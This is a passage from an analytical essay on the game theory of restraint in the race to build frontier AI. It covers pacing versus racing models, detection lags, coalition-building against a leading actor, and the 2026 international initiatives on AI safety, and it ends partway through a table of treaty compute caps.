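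An invented example compares pacing with racing. Suppose *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 a year, future profits are discounted at 15 percent a year, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ a year. If firms pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) = 0.05 a year, so the stream of profits is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times current annual profit. If they race forever, profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year but firms may lose everything, so the stream is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.1 + λ) times current annual profit. The two streams are worth the same at λ = 0.05. In general, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

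Racing is still an equilibrium at that point. When both firms slow down, each gives up some growth but also suffers less from its rival's growth. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)α without that benefit. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 here.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Stable strategies |
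|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | Only pacing |

When the hazard varies with distance above the threshold, the paper replaces λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does. The cutoffs keep the same form.

At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a similar case in which a leader slows down until its rival has caught up and then resumes racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The pause is safe while it lasts, but the firm loses its lead. Firms can hold each other to pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other races. This threat is credible in the middle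 region because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms that pace give up less growth. But safety research alone can't rule out a race. When the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Firms may also already be so far ahead of safety that waiting for it would mean giving up too much growth. In that case, even a leader following the pacing strategy keeps racing.

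### What hidden progress does to restraint

These results assume that each firm immediately sees the other's capability, but developers can use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and deployment, during which the rival can't see the new capability. For an agreement, this acts as a detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, so a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unseen until the lag ends. Even if its rival then races too, the firm keeps a lead equal to (1 − *g*) times the lag.

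The longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing depends on how much they gain from it. With the invented numbers above, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 1 year at a hazard of 0.06, 3.1 years at 0.08 and 5.8 years at 0.10. The specific lengths mean little, but they show that firms which only just prefer pacing need to see each other's work quickly. Below the lower cutoff, no degree of openness sustains pacing, and above the upper one, firms can sustain it at any lag. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so better information makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

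The paper suggests that an outside evaluator placed inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. Inspectors with access to data centres might do the same for a state. Both would need to see research in progress, because released products reveal a breach only after the company or state has gained its lead.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), gives a reason for caution about transparency. It assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, and that each firm suspects its rival may be of a type that never stops. It studies the case where risk is so high that a firm would prefer to stop if its rival did. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing can be equilibria. With high trust, two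 rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection helps here because a firm that stops can expect a rational rival to notice and follow. But it also gives firms a reason to wait, since a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to go second. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and a larger improvement can restore it.

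### How the risks add up

Whether one actor's restraint makes anyone safer depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines this with a few small tables. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that design better ones again. Going ahead is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage *r* to both. These are the payoffs to one player:

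| | The other goes ahead | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, if risks add up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Go ahead, if risks don't add up | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold back | −*r* | 0 |

Risks add up if each project is a separate gamble, like two laboratories that could each have an accident, but not if both projects depend on the same unknown fact. For example, self-improvement might either always end in disaster or never do so, in which case a second attempt would add no danger. The same value of *r* can therefore produce different games, depending on whether the risks are separate or shared.

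| Damage *r* | Risks add up | Risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both go ahead and both gain | Both go ahead and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both go ahead and both gain |
| 1.5 | Both hold back, whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

If risks don't add up at all, no value of *r* gives a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer expects the truth to be somewhere between the extremes. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for *r* between two thirds and 1, and a stag hunt for *r* between 1 and 2. So two negotiators who agree on how dangerous a single project is may still disagree about whether they need penalties or only assurance.

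Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But if one lights them anyway, the other's candles make no difference to whether the house burns down, so the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks people would end up in this bad equilibrium mainly through habit. Developers always pushed ahead when the dangers were smaller, so everyone expects them to continue.

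A player in that position gains exactly 1 by joining in, however large *r* is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a model of two powers deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes nearly everything. A catastrophe harms both equally, no matter who caused it, so its size doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Tan concludes that a greater danger wouldn't deter either power, and that smaller accidents wouldn't be a useful warning.

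That conclusion depends on each power assuming that the other will deploy. Tan contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race has begun. In that model, joint restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore work much better to prevent a race than to stop one that has started.

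### When the danger is somebody else's victory

In all these models, the reason to hold back is the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. Concentration of power harms the losers but rewards the winner, so a likely winner has no reason of its own to prevent it. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, even a joint pause ends with one state winning safely. If the winner takes everything, the other state is left with nothing, even if the pause has made AI perfectly safe.

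*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would accept another month's delay whenever it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent. A laboratory choosing for itself would require a reduction of at least 8.3 percent, about 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that threshold, disregard for the risk to the other laboratories for another 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5.

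| Case | Length of the most dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75 |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 55 months | 12 |
| A common rule binds them all | 69 months | 6 |

Gan's calculation shows that a strong enough contest can make actors race through a danger they would jointly avoid. It can't show how much of today's racing comes from rivalry, because Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce fast racing. The share attributed to rivalry also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each laboratory count all the hazard it causes closes only 39 percent of that gap.

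The incentive to seek domination is easier to examine if we leave out the risk of disaster. Suppose an actor values winning a race at *W*, losing at −*L* and joint restraint at 0. If its probability of winning is *p*, the expected value of racing is *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The actor prefers restraint only if this is negative, that is, if *p* is below *L*/(*W* + *L*). With *W* = 10 and *L* = 5, this threshold is one third.

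In the six-actor example, let each actor's chance of winning equal its share of capacity.

| Actor | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (percent) | 40 | 25 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Expected value of a race | 1 | −1.25 | −3.2 | −3.5 | −3.8 | −4.25 |

All of the six actors except A prefer joint restraint. The other five expect to lose 16 between them in a race, so they could compensate A for the 1 it would give up by holding back and still come out far ahead. But the compensation A would need rises as its share grows. A expects to gain about 1.8 from a race a year later and about 4.8 from one five years later.

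Agreement is easiest before anyone knows who will lead. If the six actors thought their chances of winning were equal, each would put its own at one in six, and all would prefer restraint. This uncertainty helps less when there are few contenders. Two equal rivals each have a one-half chance, which is above the one-third threshold, so at these values both would rather race. The actors' estimates of their own chances can also add up to more than 100 percent. If A, B and C each think they have a 40 percent chance, all three will refuse to hold back.

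Even actors who all prefer restraint are tempted to break it. Suppose six equal actors hold back and get 0 each. If one races in secret, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, which gives it an expected payoff of 4. If the others notice immediately and race as well, its chance falls back towards one in six and it expects to lose 2.5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the same effect with two states. The first to defect has close to a one-half chance of winning if its rival detects the breach quickly, and a much higher chance if it can build a lead first. With two states and the values used here, a one-half chance is enough to make racing attractive, so fast detection alone wouldn't deter either state.

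Winning the race may be worth less than the racers think. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because military strength depends largely on having many weapons and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help produce them. They also think it would be hard to establish a lead large enough to undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents. Suppose a race has only a 30 percent chance of producing a dominant winner and otherwise changes nothing. A's expected gain then falls from 1 to 0.3, which the cost of racing could easily exceed. But the others' expected losses shrink in the same proportion, so they would also do less to prevent a race.

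A shared danger can give A a reason to hold back again. Suppose a race also carries some risk of a disaster in which each actor loses 20. A then prefers restraint if the risk is above about 5 percent. After five years of growth, that threshold is about 19 percent. Fear of accidents is therefore a useful but temporary reason for restraint. If safety research succeeds, the risk falls and A loses its own reason to hold back, while the other five are as exposed to domination as before.

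### Telling the games apart

We can't tell much about actors' incentives from the fact that everyone is racing, because actors race in a prisoner's dilemma, in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and when each expects to gain from a race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, classes AI development among problems where each actor does better by defecting, whatever the others do. As support, it cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But any of these games could have produced that escalation, and two countries already at war are a poor guide to how rivals would act when they still have peace to preserve.

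*Racing to Ruin* quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, neither company prefers a race to joint restraint, though they could still be in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

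The two differ in what an actor does once it is sure that the others have stopped.

| If the others verifiably hold back | If the others race | The actor's situation |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | It races | Stag hunt |
| It races, but would accept joint restraint over a race by all | It races | Prisoner's dilemma |
| It races, and prefers a race by all to joint restraint | It races | Expects to win, or sees little danger |
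| It holds back | It holds back | Restraint already pays |

Actors seldom face rivals who have verifiably stopped racing, so evidence of their motives has to come from how they respond to offers. An actor that only wants assurance that others will hold back should be willing to open its facilities in return for access to theirs, and to sign a commitment that takes effect once enough others have signed. An actor that hopes to cheat has reason to support limits in general while resisting inspection of itself. An actor that expects to win the race would reject equal limits even with perfect inspection, but might accept them if compensated.

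A single response doesn't show whether an actor has reason to race or to hold back. A government may refuse inspectors because it has military secrets to protect, and a developer may admit them because it is confident it can hide what matters. Responses to repeated offers are better evidence. If the other parties propose a narrower inspection that leaves out the secrets and the government still refuses, secrecy becomes a less convincing explanation. When one firm slows down and its rivals follow, they may be responding to it, or they may all be short of chips. The evidence that they are responding is stronger if they slow down without a common cause and speed up again when the first firm does.

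It also helps to ask each actor privately how likely it thinks it is to come first. The answers may be unreliable, but if they add up to far more than 100 percent, some of the resistance to an agreement comes from overconfidence, which better shared measurements could reduce. If one actor gives a high figure and the others agree that it is likely to come first, better measurements would only strengthen its reasons to race.

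The actors may have different incentives. F may need only assurance that the others will hold back, while B is tempted to cheat and A would rather race. Terms that offer only assurance would satisfy F, but B could break them without penalty. Adding penalties would deter B but might put off cautious members who would have kept a lighter agreement anyway. A would still need either a payment or a credible prospect of doing worse outside the agreement.

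## Assembling a coalition of states

In the six-actor example, A is the strongest actor, with 40 percent of capacity. Unless the others compensate A for holding back, it will accept limits only if it expects to do worse by refusing. To make refusal worse for A, the others need a blocking coalition, a group whose combined capacity exceeds the strongest actor's. Four groups exceed 40 percent but would fall to 40 or below if any member left: BCD (47 percent), BCE (45), BDE (43) and BCF (42).

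Nine combinations of B, C, D, E and F outweigh A. All nine include B, because the other four total only 35 percent. C is indispensable in five of the nine, D and E in three each, and F in only one, so F has some reason to think its 5 percent will hardly matter, at least today.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that players competing for a fixed prize form a coalition just large enough to win, because every extra member takes a share and adds nothing. By this "size principle", B should pick C and F, the lightest group that outweighs A. But security against A is a public good, so a fourth member takes nothing from the first three and may lower their costs. Riker also expected larger coalitions where players are unsure of one another's weight. That condition applies here, because BCF leads A by 2 points and nobody can measure AI capacity that precisely.

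Another reason to recruit more members than the minimum is that A's capacity compounds at about 23 percent a year relative to everyone else's, so the coalition has to be larger every month. The middle column below gives A's capacity adjusted for the others' growth, so B still counts as 25, C as 12 and so on.

| Months from now | Capacity to exceed | Smallest sufficient coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | BCD, BCE, BCF, BDE |
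| 6 | 44.4 | BCD, BCE, BDEF |
| 12 | 49.2 | BCDE, BCDF, BCEF |
| 18 | 54.6 | BCDE |
| 21 | 57.5 | BCDEF |
| 24 | 60.6 | None |

BCF would fall behind A in under three months, barely long enough to agree on a text. BCD would stay ahead for about nine months, and all five together for just under two years. In the last five months of that period, the coalition would need all five members. F could then no longer assume that the others would manage without it, but it could demand very large concessions for joining. These estimates assume the coalition does nothing to slow A. If B, C and D used their nine months to bring A's growth down to 30 percent a year, they would stay ahead.

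Another weakness of BCD is that B holds 25 of its 47 points, more than C and D together. If the coalition succeeded, C and D might have exchanged one dominant actor for another. Adding E would give the other three members 30 points to B's 25. Voting rules inside a joint body could also restrain B, but only while B respects them.

Whether C, D and E join depends partly on what they expect of one another. Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threat more than to raw power, and that they balance more readily when they can count on allies. He added that they may leave the work to those allies when support is certain. He also expected some states to move to the winning side late in a conflict, once the outcome looks settled. An early coalition therefore has better prospects than a late one, even if their combined power is the same.

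A can exploit this. If D joins A, each side has 50 points, and the remaining four can no longer outweigh their opponents. If C joins A instead, the remaining four trail 48 to 52. If E does, they lead 52 to 48 but can't lose another member. A therefore needs to win over only one medium-sized partner, rather than B, its strongest rival, and offering early access to its systems might be enough to do so.

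### Why members hang back

Even states that want A limited may wait for others to act. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem for environmental treaties in the 1990s. Since nobody can compel a state to join or stay, he looked for self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose six equal actors can each make a contribution, such as refusing to sell a leader some part it needs. Every contribution benefits each of the six by 1, but the contributor also loses 2.5. An actor that contributes alone has a net loss of 1.5, so nobody contributes without an agreement. Members of an agreement decide together and contribute only if they gain as a group. Two members would not contribute, because each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, but three would, because each would get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

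| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – |

Only an agreement of three states passes both of Barrett's tests. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop contributing, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 3 to 1.5. An agreement of four fails because a member could leave and get 3 instead of 1.5. So three states join and the other three free ride. Together the six get 10.5, when they could have had 21.

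The model doesn't determine which three join. Every actor would much rather be one of the outsiders, so all six have a reason to delay signing in the hope that others will sign first. If A is compounding, that delay could use up most of the time available.

Barrett also reached a discouraging conclusion about large treaties. The next table changes the cost of contributing and leaves everything else the same.

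| Cost to the contributor | Members | Total gain | Total gain if all six contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All six states join only when the benefits of cooperation barely exceed the burdens. When full cooperation would achieve the most, two join and the agreement achieves a third of the possible gain. A long list of signatories can therefore mean that the treaty achieves little. It can also mean that the members have promised only what they would have done anyway.

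One possible remedy is a clause under which nobody contributes until all six have joined. Each actor would then get 3.5 if it joined and 0 if it didn't, so it would join. But if five joined and one held out, the five could still get 2.5 each by going ahead, so the holdout may reasonably expect them to drop the clause. The clause works only if members can bind themselves not to contribute unless all six join.

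In 2015, William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed a stronger remedy for climate agreements, a club whose members put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stay out. Suppose members in the example impose a penalty *p* on each outsider. With *k* members already contributing, an outsider gets *k* − *p* if it stays out and *k* + 1 − 2.5 = *k* − 1.5 if it joins. Joining is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1.5, however many have joined. At such a penalty, nobody leaves once all six are in, because a leaver would get 5 − *p* instead of 3.5.

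A club still needs founders, because there is no penalty until there are members to impose it. The calculation also leaves out the losses that members usually suffer when they impose penalties.

Both models assume actors of equal size, which matters a great deal for a coalition against A. Suppose B to F contribute in proportion to capacity, with C, at 12 points, giving up 2.5 and providing 1 to everyone as before. If all five contribute, each receives 5. B gives up 5.2, so it ends up slightly worse off than with no agreement, while F gives up about 1 for a net gain of about 4. The coalition needs B, but B has the least reason to join unless the others compensate it or it values A's restraint more than they do. A uniform penalty of 2 for staying out would bring in C, D, E and F but not B, which saves 3.1 before the penalty by not contributing.

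These models also assume that every contribution helps a little, whereas a blocking coalition works only if it outweighs A. This makes the smallest coalitions more stable than Barrett's model implies, because if any member left BCD, all of them would be exposed. Larger coalitions don't have this protection. If all five have joined, any one of C, D, E or F could leave today and the others would still outweigh A. So the coalition that would last longest against A's growth is also the one in which most members can free ride. The models leave out that growth. Their payoffs don't change with delay, while in the six-actor example waiting two years makes the agreement worthless as a counterweight.

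### What middle powers could use

Actual states are in a weaker position than A's rivals in the example, at least in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. By this estimate, even a coalition of every other country, including China, would have less compute than the United States. The rest of the world is similarly far behind the United States and China in models. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, those two countries released 73 cutting-edge models between them in 2024, and all others released 13.

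Middle powers would therefore have to rely on other assets, such as their markets and the parts they supply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match either superpower, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. That is a more modest aim than blocking, because a state can keep a choice of suppliers and still be unable to restrain any of them.

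*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, argues that the right strategy for middle powers depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Fast progress and a large gap produce what the essay calls Chokepoint World, where the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems. Concentration of power is also most likely in this case.

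One proposal is for states to pool AI development. The EU plans a €20 billion programme of AI gigafactories, sites that can host up to 100,000 advanced chips. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants the EU to open them to other middle powers in return for money and access to those countries' own facilities. It also recommends joint research on alternatives to today's AI methods, in case these reach their limits. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that existing and planned computing power in Europe and other mid-sized economies would probably be enough to build competitive models.

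Barrett's free-riding problem is much smaller for pooled development than for restraint, because members can refuse access to anyone who hasn't contributed. That may explain why most middle powers prefer pooled development to joint regulation.

The objections are mainly that the project would be too small and too exposed to pressure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. A 100,000-chip site would be small by comparison, even with newer chips that are each worth more than one H100. The chips would come largely from Nvidia, an American company. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington might see an independent set of chips, models and services as a threat to national security and respond with bilateral deals that break up the group. Such a deal would be like A's offer to D in the six-actor example. Even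 if the project succeeded, it would add another competitor to the race, which usually raises the danger in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

A second option is for states to use their positions in the supply chain as bargaining leverage. Winter-Levy considers leverage at a chokepoint valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But few states have such a position, and building one can take decades. The essay's example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

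The essay recommends that a state holding a chokepoint use it to secure continued access to American systems. This protects that state, but it doesn't limit the United States, which gets the part it needs and keeps growing. To restrain a leader, several suppliers would have to withhold their parts together and ask for limits instead of access. Each would then give up a private benefit for a public good, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

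Governments could also set conditions for selling AI in their markets. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in November that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a set of voluntary safety commitments, before entering a market (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, asks every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have the right to switch off whatever they have bought (Berliner Zeitung, *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*).

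Making market access conditional on safety comes closest to Nordhaus's club, except that the penalty falls on companies instead of states. Its strength depends on the size of the combined market. If Barbados alone insists on an off switch, a developer can stop selling there, and Barbados loses the product. A large bloc has a better chance, but if the developer still withdrew, the bloc's firms would lose the best systems while competitors elsewhere kept using them. That disadvantage would grow with the frontier premium. Safety conditions also do little about concentration as such, because a developer could meet all of them and still grow faster than everyone else.

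A state can instead align with one superpower. On Walt's account, this may be a small state's best option, but events in 2026 showed how insecure it is. Anthropic extended access to its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted the restrictions on both companies. Such treatment makes the United States look more threatening without making it stronger. On Walt's theory, this should push allies towards balancing, but there is little sign so far that it has.

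Many states will combine these strategies. But aligning with a superpower may conflict with the other three, since the superpower can deny access to states that join a rival project or interfere with its companies.

### What states did in 2026

On 21 September, Norway and Finland launched a joint statement at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists its first signatories, who were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, according to *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

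The signatories call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They call on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

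The statement imposes no legal obligations on its signatories. It creates no agency and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and it does not call outright for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A day after the launch, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

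By late November 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as reported in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Barrett's model predicts this growth when membership requires almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how many would stay if the terms became demanding. The signatories have some leverage. For example, the chip-machine maker ASML is based in the Netherlands. But no signatory has offered to use its leverage, and the concern expressed in the statement is AI systems that escape control, not countries or companies that become much more powerful than the rest.

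Macron convened about 50 participants on 9 November, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society organisations, according to a Canadian government statement cited in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

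The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the talks, but their countries are not among the six signatories on the Canadian list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* conflicts with that list by naming Japan as an initial endorser.

The commitments are more specific than those of September. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account, from a French presidential communiqué:

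- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- Participants will develop a common framework for evaluation and publish non-sensitive results in a public repository.
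- They will also strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents.

The communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would not work without regulators to follow up.

The Paris Call could still help a later agreement, since independent evaluation would shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model if it covered unreleased AI systems. The group is a weak counterweight to a leader. Its six founding states account for well under a tenth of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic bring far more computing power, but they are American companies, and the events of June suggest that Washington could overrule any promise they make to foreign governments. Meanwhile, Google and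 Meta can benefit from any safety the signatories achieve without accepting any of the duties.

Macron's condition on market access would supply the penalty that the Paris Call lacks. By late November he could claim the signatures of 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders, so the potential market had grown. But France alone can't close the European single market to a company, and Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that no official EU representative took part in the Paris meeting.

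Concentration of power came up most directly at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that institutions created after the Second World War were not equipped for this. Mottley said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in this concentration.

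The summit's main proposal has a narrower purpose. Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks that would cover safety tests, standards, transparency and cross-border incident reporting. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) summarises his opening speech, in which he spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology and did not assume a single model for all countries. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

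Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, but the hosts' closing declaration lists no donors. Gill cites World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A state that can't test a model or investigate an incident must rely on the leader's account, so the fund might do more for a future coalition than another declaration.

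Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch argued that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce existing European law and laws against computer intrusion now. His objection about time is serious, because the whole window in the six-actor example is under two years. But enforcement against individual companies depends on the governments where they operate, and one of those governments is the state whose lead the others may need to limit.

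US and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, and after their presidents met that week, Washington announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announced measures let the two governments communicate but do not limit either country's AI development.

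The dialogue is between the two states with the most compute. If each would hold back once it was sure the other would too, better communication could help them reach the cooperative equilibrium of a stag hunt. Other states would have less reason to be reassured, because in the example A and B together hold 65 percent and no coalition can block A without B. An understanding between A and B might restrain both, or it might let them divide the advantages and leave C, D, E and F without the partner they need to block A.

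Pax Silica is the clearest example of a coalition relevant to AI-driven concentration of power. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first members, and India joined in February 2026. Its founding declaration, a non-binding statement of intent, aims to reduce dependence on rivals, above all China.

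| Initiative | First participants | Notable absentees | Obligations and sanctions | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | United States and allies | China | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains | Power |
| Call for Control | 20 states and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | No obligations or sanctions | Safety |
| US–China dialogue | United States and China | Everyone else | Talks and an incident channel | Safety, with effects on power |
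| Paris Call | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil-society groups | United States, China, Google, Meta | Voluntary commitments, no sanctions | Safety |
| Bridgetown summit | UN and Barbados as hosts | No American or Chinese commitment | A call for a framework within a year | Safety, with speeches on power |

Pax Silica supports the leading state, the United States, rather than limiting it. Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory chips that American developers can't easily replace, and their membership helps keep those supplies flowing. To China, Pax Silica looks like a balancing coalition that already includes the strongest actor. States have joined it more readily than they have joined efforts at restraint because each expects private benefits, such as investment and access, whether or not anyone contributes to a wider public good.

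Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica and also signed the Call for Control. These commitments don't conflict as long as the Call requires nothing of its signatories. A demanding agreement would force such states to choose, and most of their concrete benefits currently come from the American side. Britain, another member of Pax Silica, plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, so members could at least use that forum to propose specific limits to the states that have so far stayed out.

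## Choosing what to cap, share or promise

A coalition that wants to limit a leader can ask it to slow down, give others access to its systems, hand over part of its profits, or promise not to use its power against them.

### Caps on compute and training

A cap can apply to the compute used to train one model, to all the compute that a country or firm has, or to what a model can do. A moratorium stops some kinds of development altogether. Treaty drafts usually cap training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such thresholds as an initial filter for models that may be dangerous. It finds that proposed treaties generally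 set lower thresholds than legislation does.

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A much more detailed one came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades, with these limits:

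| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
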